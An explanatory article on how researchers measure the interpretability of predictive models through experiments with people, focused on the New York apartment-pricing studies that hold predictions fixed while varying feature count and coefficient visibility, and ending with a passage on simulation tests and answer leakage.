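# Measuring model interpretability with human subjects: experiments that separate transparency from accuracy

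## Why interpretability is measured by what people do

A predictive model is a rule that uses facts about a case, called features, to guess something unknown, such as what an apartment will sell for or whether a borrower will repay. Interpretability is, roughly, how well people can understand how a model gets from its features to its output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain a model, or present it, in terms a human can understand. This definition does not include a way to measure interpretability. In one line of research, researchers measure it by giving people a model's predictions along with some view of the model, then scoring what those people do.

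A linear regression is among the simplest predictive models. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's coefficient, and adds up the results together with one constant. A fitting procedure picks these numbers so that the predictions come as close as possible to outcomes already on record. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this one for apartments in New York City:

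predicted price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, the formula gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000, or $840,000. The apartment sold for $849,000. Anyone can redo the sum or work out what a second bathroom would add, but that doesn't make the answer right. For a two-bathroom apartment of 1,990 square feet, the formula gives $2.43 million, while the buyer paid $2.9 million.

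### Two routes to an interpretable model

The first route is to keep the model simple and show its internals. Examples include the regression above, a short decision tree, and a point system that a user can memorise. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, point out that a linear model with a great many variables is hard to read even when all its internals are visible.

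Hong and colleagues, like many others, sort models by their structure, so decision trees count as "white boxes" and neural networks as black boxes. For experiments, it is more useful to sort models by what the user sees. A clear model's internals are visible to the participant, while a black-box model shows only its inputs and output. By this definition, the apartment regression becomes a black box if someone hides its coefficients.

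The second route leaves a complex model unchanged and adds an explanation afterwards. For large language models and many other modern systems, this is often the only option because nobody knows how to build an equivalent that is interpretable by design, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026). A common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. LIME, a well-known method, makes small changes to an input, records how the complex model's output changes, then fits a simple model to those records and uses its coefficients as the scores.

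For the 750-square-foot apartment, the formula shows directly that the bathroom contributes $350,000 and the floor area $750,000. For a neural network, the scores are approximations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that attribution methods can disagree with one another and do not always reflect the underlying model.

### A property that nobody can set or read directly

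Both routes assume that a simpler model or an added explanation will help the people who have to use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that inspecting the model cannot confirm this. They treat interpretability as a latent property, much as psychologists treat intelligence, which means researchers can only infer it. Experimenters can change factors that might influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the coefficients or the layout of the screen. They can then record the outcomes it ought to influence, namely whether people can predict the model's output, follow it when it is right and catch it when it is wrong. In the version published at the CHI conference in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability "fundamentally human" and hold that behaviour, not intuition, has to define it.

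A model therefore need not have a single degree of interpretability. A factor can improve one outcome and worsen another, and a view of the model that helps a regulator learn why a bank refused a loan may be useless to an engineer looking for a bug.

Asking people whether they understand a model would be cheaper than watching them use it, but their answers are a poor guide. In the first of the apartment experiments, the four studies in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people price apartments with a model's help, participants expressed slightly more confidence in a small clear model than in a larger black-box one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their own price estimates stayed equally close to both. (The confidence gap did not reappear in the second experiment.)

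*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper mismatch between confidence and performance. Its 377 participants studied example images and heat maps to work out which visual patterns six image models respond to. They felt most confident about DINOv2's patterns, but the model ranked last on two of the three measures of how well people identified the patterns, and second to last on the third. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were entirely correct.

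Hong and colleagues raise a different objection to measuring interpretability this way. They interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and came to see interpretability as something that people in different roles negotiate with one another, which a test of one person at a screen cannot capture. They seem right that the experiments leave this out. But their objection does not support the older habit of declaring a model interpretable by looking at it, because the negotiation also depends on what each person can do with the model.

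### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest kind, application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out the real task. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* with eight sleep-medicine professionals, who marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They marked the disruptions by hand, with a black-box AI, and with an AI that also displayed explanations. When the AI was used to check a first manual pass, the transparent version improved the marking of individual events by a median of about 30% over the black-box version. Both transparency and using the AI as a later check took extra time. The sample was small, as is usual when the participants are specialists and each has to get through hours of recordings.

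Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but gives them a simplified task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or name the change to an input that would flip the model's answer. The study by Colin and colleagues is an evaluation of this kind.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy for interpretability instead of experiments with people. A researcher might count the rules in a model, or delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most suitable once experiments with people have validated the proxy. It may also be the only acceptable option when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

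The cheaper levels of evaluation are useful only to the extent that their results predict those of the more expensive ones, and where researchers have tested this, the connection looks weak. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions using heat maps that overlapped with the true basis of those decisions by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. One explanation method can therefore score higher than another on a computational measure without being detectably more useful to people.

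Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from simplified tasks carry over to real decisions. They showed people 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether each plate exceeded a certain level of fat. One explanation displayed similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants who predicted the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar plates. Participants who made the judgement themselves, with the AI's advice, trusted and preferred the ingredient list, even though they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar plates.

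### How many papers report a test with people

Tests with people are rare in explainable AI research. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which only 253 also contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

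The figure is almost certainly too low, because the search terms left out the word "study". The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" and none of the listed phrases would not have reached the scorers. Suh and colleagues write that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

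Surveys of narrower sets of papers find higher rates of user studies. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used domain experts, so about 5% of the papers reached the top level. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to check 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of 25 spot checks. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

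For machine-learning research, between a tenth and a fifth is probably a fairer estimate than 0.7%. That is still a small minority, and some of the tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as including a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Transparency and accuracy change together

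Even a large and careful test with people can mislead if it compares the wrong things. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses do better with a transparent scorecard, which adds up points for factors such as age and blood pressure, than with a neural network. One group of nurses uses the scorecard to judge which of 100 patients need intensive care, and another group judges the same patients using the network. The scorecard group makes more correct decisions, and the hospital concludes that transparency helped.

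Perhaps it did, but the scorecard may also be more accurate. If the scorecard is right for 90 patients and the network for 83, nurses who copy every answer without looking at the points will be right for seven more patients with the scorecard.

The comparison still fails when the two models are equally accurate. Suppose each is right about 84 of 100 patients. Of the scorecard's 16 mistakes, 10 are ones that any nurse would notice, such as rating an unconscious patient as low-risk, while only 3 of the network's mistakes are that obvious. Nurses who fix the obvious mistakes and copy everything else will get 94 right with the scorecard and 87 with the network. The gap is again seven patients, even though no nurse has used the scorecard's transparency.

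Accuracy is a confound in this example because it changes along with the factor under study and could produce the same result. The particular cases that each model gets wrong are another confound. There is good reason to think the accuracy confound is large. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanation separately. Their 327 participants classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first alone and then with a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Each classifier highlighted the words that drove its decision, random words, or nothing.

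Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. With the most accurate classifier, any highlighting lowered trust, while with the one of medium accuracy, only random highlighting did. If the more accurate classifier had also been the one with explanations, a researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of accuracy for an effect of the explanations.

The usual safeguards of experimental design are useful, but they don't remove this problem. Random assignment uses chance to decide which version of the experiment, or condition, each participant gets. Both groups then have a similar mix of careful and careless nurses, but the scorecard and the network still differ as much as before. Pre-registration means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they collect data, so that they can't search afterwards for whichever comparison happened to work.

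A no-model baseline, in which people decide unaided, shows whether having a model helps at all and on which cases it does harm. Baselines can also overturn a result. In earlier experiments on image models, participants saw examples of what one part of a model responds to, then picked which of two new images would also activate it. They scored 83% for one model and 80% for another. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative examples with nearly useless ones, scores should have fallen to 50%, but they were still 60.0% for the first model and 53.6% for the second. The second model therefore had the larger gain over its baseline.

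To remove the confound between transparency and accuracy, an experimenter has to hold the predictions constant. If every condition shows the same predictions for the same cases, accuracy and the pattern of mistakes are the same in every group, and with random assignment any systematic difference in behaviour has to come from how the experimenter presented the model. The apartment experiments use this prediction-matched design. The design does not identify which part of the presentation caused the difference, since a clear model with more features also puts more numbers on the screen.

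## Holding the predictions fixed while changing what people see

In the first of the apartment experiments, 1,250 people estimated what the same twelve apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. About a fifth had no help. The rest saw a model's prediction for each apartment, which was the same in every condition for eleven of the twelve. Some people could see how a short formula produced the prediction, while others saw eight features but not how the model combined them.

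Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions in a 2 × 2 design. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage, the two most predictive) or eight. The other six were the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the maintenance fee, how long the apartment had been for sale, and its distances from the subway and from a school. The model was also either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box.

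| | Clear | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 248 people | 247 people |
| Eight features | 247 people | 256 people |

The other 252 people formed the no-model baseline.

A 2 × 2 design lets researchers make two comparisons with the same participants. They can compare all 495 people who saw a clear model with all 503 who saw a black box, then regroup the same people by the number of features. They can also check whether the two factors interact. For example, visible coefficients might help when there are two of them but get in the way when there are eight. Separate experiments on transparency and the number of features would miss that.

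All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two. If the two-feature groups had seen only bathrooms and square footage, they would have known less about the apartments than the eight-feature groups, and that alone could have changed their price estimates. Arrows ran from the features in use to a box labelled "model", so participants shown a black-box model still knew which features it used.

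The drawback is that people in the two-feature conditions had information their model didn't use. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that is very good at predicting who will go to the movies this week but has no data showing that one person's leg is in a cast. People who use models are often in this position. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention a screening rule for sleep apnea that uses five yes-or-no features, while the doctor using it also has the patient's records and an interview.

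### What participants did

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had approval ratings above 97%, and each earned a flat $2.50. The instructions for the clear conditions explained the formula in plain English. For the two-feature model, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told people that each bathroom is worth $350,000, that the model values square footage in the same way, and that it then subtracts an "adjustment factor" of $260,000. Before starting, participants had to state correctly how many of the eight features the model used. This confirmed that they had noticed the number of features, but the experiment did not similarly test whether they understood the coefficients.

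Participants first completed a training phase with ten apartments in random order. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price themselves and then learned what the apartment had sold for. This taught them something about the market and how far to trust the model. Two of the ten were nearly identical studios of 540 square feet, equally far from the subway and from a school, with maintenance fees a dollar apart. The model's displayed prediction was $600,000 for both, but one had sold for $455,000 and the other for $795,000. An attentive participant would have learned that the model's predictions could be far too high or far too low, with little on the screen to indicate when.

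Then came twelve new apartments, this time without the real prices. For each apartment, people with a model went through three steps:

1. They looked at the apartment and the model, guessed what the model would predict by moving a slider between zero and $3 million, and rated their confidence in the guess on a five-point scale.
2. They saw the model's prediction next to their guess and rated their confidence that the model was right.
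3. With both numbers still on the screen, they gave their own estimate of the selling price and rated their confidence in it.

Participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. They gave their own estimate of the price afterwards, because the researchers wanted to know how people use the prediction. Since nobody estimated the price before seeing the model's prediction, we cannot tell from this experiment how much the model changed anyone's estimate. The third experiment added that measurement. The guess also stayed visible during the last step and may have drawn people's final estimates towards it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later suspected.

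People in the baseline condition saw the same training apartments and feedback, but they gave only their own price estimate and their confidence in it.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary and appeared in random order. The last two had too many bathrooms for their size, and both models overpriced them. People tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, so the researchers always put these two last so that this would not affect responses to the ordinary apartments.

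### Building two models that display the same price

Two regressions with different numbers of features normally give different predictions. To make them agree, the researchers tied the coefficients together, rounded the output and chose the apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first fitted the two-feature model to data from the real-estate website StreetEasy on apartments sold between 2013 and 2015. They then replaced each coefficient with a round number within a quarter of a standard error of it. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically shift if the model were fitted to a different sample of apartments, so the rounding was small compared with the uncertainty already in the estimates. The rounding produced the pricing formula, which adds 350,000 for each bathroom and 1,000 for each square foot to a constant of −260,000.

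For the eight-feature model, they kept these three numbers, fitted only the remaining six coefficients, and rounded those too. If they had fitted all eight features freely, the value assigned to a bathroom would have changed, because apartments with more bathrooms also tend to have more bedrooms and more rooms, and the fit would have divided that value among them. With the three numbers fixed, the eight-feature model is the two-feature formula plus six adjustments.

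The first test apartment has one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet, and it works out like this:

| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Square feet | 925 | 1,000 | 925,000 |
| Constant | | | −260,000 |
| Two-feature prediction | | | 1,015,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −25,000 | −75,000 |
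| Days on the market | 80 | −200 | −16,000 |
| Maintenance fee in dollars | 954 | −110 | −104,940 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.173 | 100,000 | 17,300 |
| Miles from a school | 0.312 | 100,000 | 31,200 |
| Eight-feature prediction | | | 957,560 |

The six adjustments add up to −$57,440. Participants never saw that difference because the screen rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000, so both models' predictions appeared as $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

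The two predictions still differ after rounding if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. So the researchers drew the ten training apartments and the ten ordinary test apartments only from those where the rounded predictions agreed.

The researchers also wanted the model to look about as accurate as it really was. If it had happened to price all ten apartments almost perfectly, participants would have had good reason to copy it. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of ten from the apartments where the models agreed. They sorted the errors within each set, from the worst underestimate to the worst overestimate, and averaged each position across all the sets. Rounded, this gave ten typical errors: −$500,000, −$300,000, −$200,000 twice, −$100,000, zero twice, $100,000 twice and $300,000. For each error, they picked two apartments at random, one for training and one for testing. They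 repeated the draw until neither the training set nor the testing set had more than three apartments with the same combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The training and test sets therefore had the same pattern of rounded errors, so what people learned in training about the model's reliability was still true in the test.

### Where the match stops

With one exception, the prices on the screen were the same across models for the apartments in the experiment. The models themselves are not "functionally identical", although the published abstract describes them that way.

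One of the training apartments has two bedrooms, one bathroom, 850 square feet and a high maintenance fee. The two-feature model predicts $940,000 and the eight-feature model predicts $850,600, a gap of $89,400, but both display $900,000. The exception to this matching is the eleventh test apartment, the first of the unusual pair. Its predictions are $1,190,000 and $1,099,550, so the models display $1.2 million and $1.1 million. The gap is almost the same, at $90,450, and the displayed prices differ mainly because of where the rounding boundaries fall.

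Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would have preferred two real apartments that were unusual and on which both models made the same large mistake, but their data contained none. They kept the eleventh apartment anyway, and comparing the clear model with the black box on it is still fair as long as the number of features stays the same. For the twelfth, they invented an apartment that both models price at $1.5 million, so the predictions match but there is no real selling price to compare them with.

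Larger disagreements are easy to produce. If the first test apartment's maintenance fee rose from $954 to $2,954, the eight-feature prediction would fall by $220,000 and would be displayed as $700,000. The two-feature prediction would still be $1.0 million, because that model ignores the fee. The selection rule excludes apartments like this from the ordinary set, even though the choice between two features and eight matters most for them, since the extra six features change the prediction. The run of errors is likewise typical only of apartments on which the models agree, and may not be typical of the whole neighbourhood.

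Rounding leaves a small mismatch in the clear conditions as well. For the first test apartment, the two-feature formula gives $1,015,000, which is $15,000 away from the price on the screen, and the eight-feature formula gives $957,560, which is $42,440 away. Over the ten ordinary test apartments, though, the mismatch averages about $27,000 for the two-feature model and $31,000 for the eight-feature one. That $4,000 difference is tiny next to the differences the experiment found in how well people predicted the model's output, so it can't explain much of them.

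### What a difference between conditions means

The model's displayed prediction is *m*, the price the apartment sold for is *a*, and the participant's final estimate of that price is *u*. The participant's deviation from the model is |*m* − *u*|, and the participant's error is |*a* − *u*|. For an ordinary apartment, *m* and *a* are the same in all four conditions. If the average deviation or error differs between conditions by more than chance would explain, the presentation must have led people to choose different values of *u*.

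The design therefore isolates the effect of presentation. Because it is 2 × 2, the researchers can also attribute a difference to the visible coefficients, the stated number of features, or the combination. One of their pre-registered hypotheses was that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature model. This compares the versions most people would expect to be the most and least interpretable, but it changes both factors at once, so the researchers could not tell from this comparison which factor caused a difference.

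The baseline condition isn't matched to the others, because people without a model saw no prediction and also skipped the step of guessing what the model would predict. Comparing them with everyone else therefore measures the combined effect of having a model and guessing its prediction. That comparison is still useful, and on the ordinary apartments people did better with a model than without one.

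This design cannot show whether simpler models are more or less accurate than complex ones, because the researchers removed any difference in accuracy before the experiment began. Both models explain 82% of the variation in the apartments' prices, partly because of how the researchers built the second model. They fixed three of its numbers in advance, and an eight-feature regression with every coefficient free to move would have fitted the recorded sales at least as well. Someone choosing a model for real use has to consider its accuracy as well as how people behave with it, and the experiment provides evidence only about behaviour.

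This design also can't show how people fare when the models disagree. A person with the two-feature model might or might not notice a huge maintenance fee, which that model leaves out, and mark the price down to account for it. The ordinary apartments don't test this, because the other six features wouldn't have changed any of their displayed prices.

There are also many tasks for which nobody can build the matched pair, such as image recognition and language processing, where complex models tend to outperform simple ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left complex models out because including them would have reintroduced the accuracy confound. They argue that their black-box conditions are still relevant to these models, because participants had no reason to think the hidden model was a linear regression rather than, for example, a neural network.

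This seems right about people's beliefs, but less so about their experience. During training, they saw the box make the mistakes of a linear regression, such as pricing two similar studios identically. A neural network trained on photographs might have made different mistakes, and people might have learned to treat it differently.

### Ten answers from each person

The 998 people with a model each priced ten ordinary apartments, which makes 9,980 prices. Each person's answers are related, so it would be wrong to analyse the prices as independent evidence. Someone who thinks New York apartments are cheap will repeatedly guess below the model's prediction, and someone who copies the model will deviate by zero all ten times. After such a person's first few answers, the rest add little information.

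*Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* covers a distant field with the same problem, and warns that analyses which ignore it understate the uncertainty and produce p-values that are too optimistic. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions really had the same effect.)

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that researchers use to analyse the answers, and it has nothing to do with the models that predict the apartment prices. In its simplest form it splits each answer into three parts:

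deviation = average for the condition + this person's usual distance from that average + whatever is left over

The condition average, which the researchers want to know, is a fixed effect. Each person's usual distance from that average is a random effect, because the participants are a sample from a larger population and the analysis estimates how much people in that population vary. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), the standard reference for this kind of analysis, uses the example of 18 people whose reactions slowed as they went short of sleep. Their average reaction time was about 251 milliseconds at the start and rose by about 10 milliseconds a day. The standard deviation between people was about 25 milliseconds for the starting time and about 6 milliseconds a day for the slowdown.

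Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 250 people in each of two conditions price ten apartments each. People's usual deviations vary with a standard deviation of $60,000, and each person's single answers scatter around that person's own level with a standard deviation of $100,000. Averaging someone's ten answers reduces the scatter, but it does nothing about the person's own level. In thousands of dollars, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is

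√(2 × (60² + 100² ÷ 10) ÷ 250) ≈ 6.1

An analyst who treats the 2,500 answers in each condition as unrelated would calculate

√(2 × (60² + 100²) ÷ 2,500) ≈ 3.3

Suppose the conditions differ by $8,000. The correct calculation gives a difference of 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. An analyst who used the careless calculation would get 2.4, which passes the usual test of statistical significance, and would report an effect of transparency that the data do not support.

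Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model for each outcome. Their tests comparing the four conditions have 994 degrees of freedom, which is 998 people minus one for each condition. (Degrees of freedom are, loosely, the number of independent pieces of information left after estimating the averages.) An analysis that treated each answer as independent would have had nearly 10,000 degrees of freedom. The study's code and data are public, so anyone can rerun the tests.

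Answers can cluster by apartment as well as by person. *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer* reports a similarly designed experiment, in which 398 people judged the same 20 food products in one of four conditions. Scores tended to be similar within each person and within each product. A mixed-effects model can include random effects for both people and products. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains in lay terms that some participants are better than others and some items are harder for everyone.

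Every participant in the apartment experiments saw the same apartments. An apartment that is hard for everyone therefore raises the errors in all four conditions by the same amount, and the increase cancels out when the conditions are compared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered showing each person a random selection but decided against it, because the extra noise would have made real differences harder to detect. They used a small pilot to help choose the number of participants, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 or more in how closely people followed the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one.

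An effect of presentation that varies from one apartment to the next does not cancel. If visible coefficients help with large apartments and hurt with small ones, for example, the average effect over ten apartments depends on how many of them are large. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains the problem with a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". To conclude that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs, researchers would have to generalize to thousands of words that nobody tested.

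Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say their analysis controls for differences between participants, so a small p-value is good evidence that other people would behave the same way with these ten apartments. The case for extending the result to other apartments depends on how carefully the researchers chose the ten. They matched the errors and limited repeated layouts, which is more than many experiments do, but ten is still a small number.

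### The same apartments at a tenth of the price

One worry about the first experiment is that most Americans don't know what a one-bedroom apartment in Manhattan costs. When $1 million for 925 square feet already looks absurd, people may rely on the model because they have no other basis for judging the price, and they may not notice when a prediction really is absurd.

For the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the selling prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical prices in the United States. They also divided the models' coefficients by ten, except the one for the maintenance fee, so a bathroom was now worth $35,000 and a square foot $100. The maintenance fee coefficient stayed at −110 per dollar, but the fee was a tenth as large, so it took a tenth as much off the price. The two-feature prediction for the first test apartment became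 $101,500. The only other change to the design was the description of the neighbourhood.

The researchers recruited 750 people who had not taken part before. Each of the five conditions, including the baseline, had between 147 and 152 participants. Two of the pre-registered hypotheses were unchanged, but the one about unusual apartments was more specific. In the first experiment, the researchers had predicted only that the conditions would differ, in either direction. Now they predicted that people with a clear model would be worse at correcting its mistakes, and that the effect would be stronger for the more unusual apartment. Predicting this pattern in advance made for a harder test than noting it again afterwards.

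The second experiment largely reproduced the main results on predicting the model, following it and correcting it, so chance and New York prices are both unlikely explanations for them. It is weaker evidence that the results hold more widely, because it used the same apartments, the same two phases, the same pair of formulas on a smaller scale and the same online marketplace. If something about those apartments had produced a result in the first experiment, it would very likely have done so again.

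## Predicting what the model will say

In the first two apartment experiments, simulation error measures how far a person's guess was from the model's prediction. It is |*m* − *u*ₘ|, where *m* is again the model's prediction and *u*ₘ is the person's guess. Someone who guesses $900,000 when the model predicts $1.0 million has a simulation error of $100,000. The apartment's selling price isn't part of the calculation, so a person can have an error of zero even when the model's prediction is far from that price.

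These are the average simulation errors for the ten ordinary apartments. Prices in the second experiment were a tenth of those in the first.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $22,000 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that the clear two-feature model would be easiest to simulate, and it was in both experiments. Its advantage over the other three conditions was about twelve standard errors in the first experiment (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and about ten in the second (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).

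Transparency alone didn't produce this advantage. In the first experiment, showing the coefficients reduced the average error by $74,000 when the model had two features, but the error was slightly higher with visible coefficients when it had eight. The F statistic for this interaction was 41.5 in the first experiment and 43.1 in the second, where a value of about 4 would have been statistically significant.

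An average error of $132,000 is still large for people who had the whole formula on the screen. Anyone who did the sum exactly would have been off by about $27,000 on average, because of the rounding. Many people must have estimated instead of calculating, or made mistakes.

At the other extreme, someone who ignored the apartments and always guessed $1.2 million, close to the average of the model's ten predictions, would have been off by $390,000. All four groups did much better, including those who never saw a coefficient.

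The black-box groups may have learned something about the model from the training apartments, but they may also just have known that bigger apartments cost more. The model's predictions missed the actual selling prices by about $180,000 on average. Someone who knew every selling price but nothing about the model could therefore have guessed those prices and missed the model's predictions by the same average amount. Only the clear two-feature group did better than that. When a model is roughly right, people can predict its output fairly well by estimating the true price, and their simulation error does not show whether they did that or used knowledge of the model.

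A pilot for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment provides separate evidence that people learned the two-feature formula. Participants priced each apartment themselves before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model came closer to the prediction than people in the other conditions did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had probably learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments and applied them to the new one. This could be a benefit of simple, clear models, but it could also pull people towards the model's answer when that answer is wrong.

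### New inputs and changed inputs

The apartment experiments required forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for one input and has to predict what it would be if that input changed. For example, the two-feature model prices a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet at $840,000. Someone who understands the formula can work out that a second bathroom would raise that to $1,190,000 without redoing the whole calculation.

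Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a lawyer whose client received a high score from a risk-assessment model. The lawyer may want to check that the score follows from the model, which requires forward simulation. They may also want to argue about how much the score would change if some fact about the client were slightly different, which requires counterfactual simulation.

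Slack and colleagues gave both tasks to 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and reported making a real effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. (A logistic regression adds up weighted features, as the apartment formula does, and converts the total into a probability.) The inputs had names like "a" and "b" and no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge.

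For the regression and the network, participants used a worksheet to work through every multiplication and addition. One input then changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer without another worksheet, although their earlier calculations stayed on the screen. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would have been right half the time.

| | Right on the new input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
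|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the worksheet, people could run the neural network better than chance, but they could hardly predict how it would respond to a change. Slack and colleagues conclude that the network fails the counterfactual test, because 54% was not significantly better than guessing after correcting for the 28 statistical tests they considered. The result would have passed the usual threshold without that correction, so "barely better than guessing" is probably a fairer description than "no better".

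They also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each answer, including arithmetic and yes-or-no comparisons. In one of their decision trees, an answer five branches down takes 17 operations and an answer ten branches down takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network.

Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. The regressions and networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model. The number of operations therefore seems to be a good guide to how much work simulation takes, but a less certain guide to whether people succeed. By hand, the two-feature apartment formula takes two multiplications and two additions or subtractions, while the eight-feature formula takes eight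 of each.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can raise people's scores on a simulation test without teaching them anything about the model. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation lists a low income, a short credit history and a 92% estimated chance of rejection. Anyone asked to predict the model's decision can read it off the explanation. This is called answer leakage. The apartment formula avoids answer leakage because its coefficients don't include the price of any particular apartment, and a person who can use them for one apartment can use them for all.

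Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so they reveal the answer if people are tested on the cases being explained. Three earlier studies had tested people this way. Hase and Bansal instead used cases that the explanations did not cover.

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks: whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

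- LIME, which scores the features that mattered most.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar case that the model has learned from.
- Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the model's output flips.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

The forward test went like this:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs.
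2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits flipped the output, so always predicting no change was no better than guessing.

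Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. A participant who always gave the correct answer to the case, whatever the model said, would therefore score only 50%, so knowing about films or incomes was not enough to succeed. Participants had to answer every question. Letting them skip some would have favoured explanations that apply to only a few cases.

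Before seeing explanations, people predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Prototype raised their accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18). Every other interval included zero. Composite, which gave people the most information, added less than half a point on incomes and about four points on reviews.

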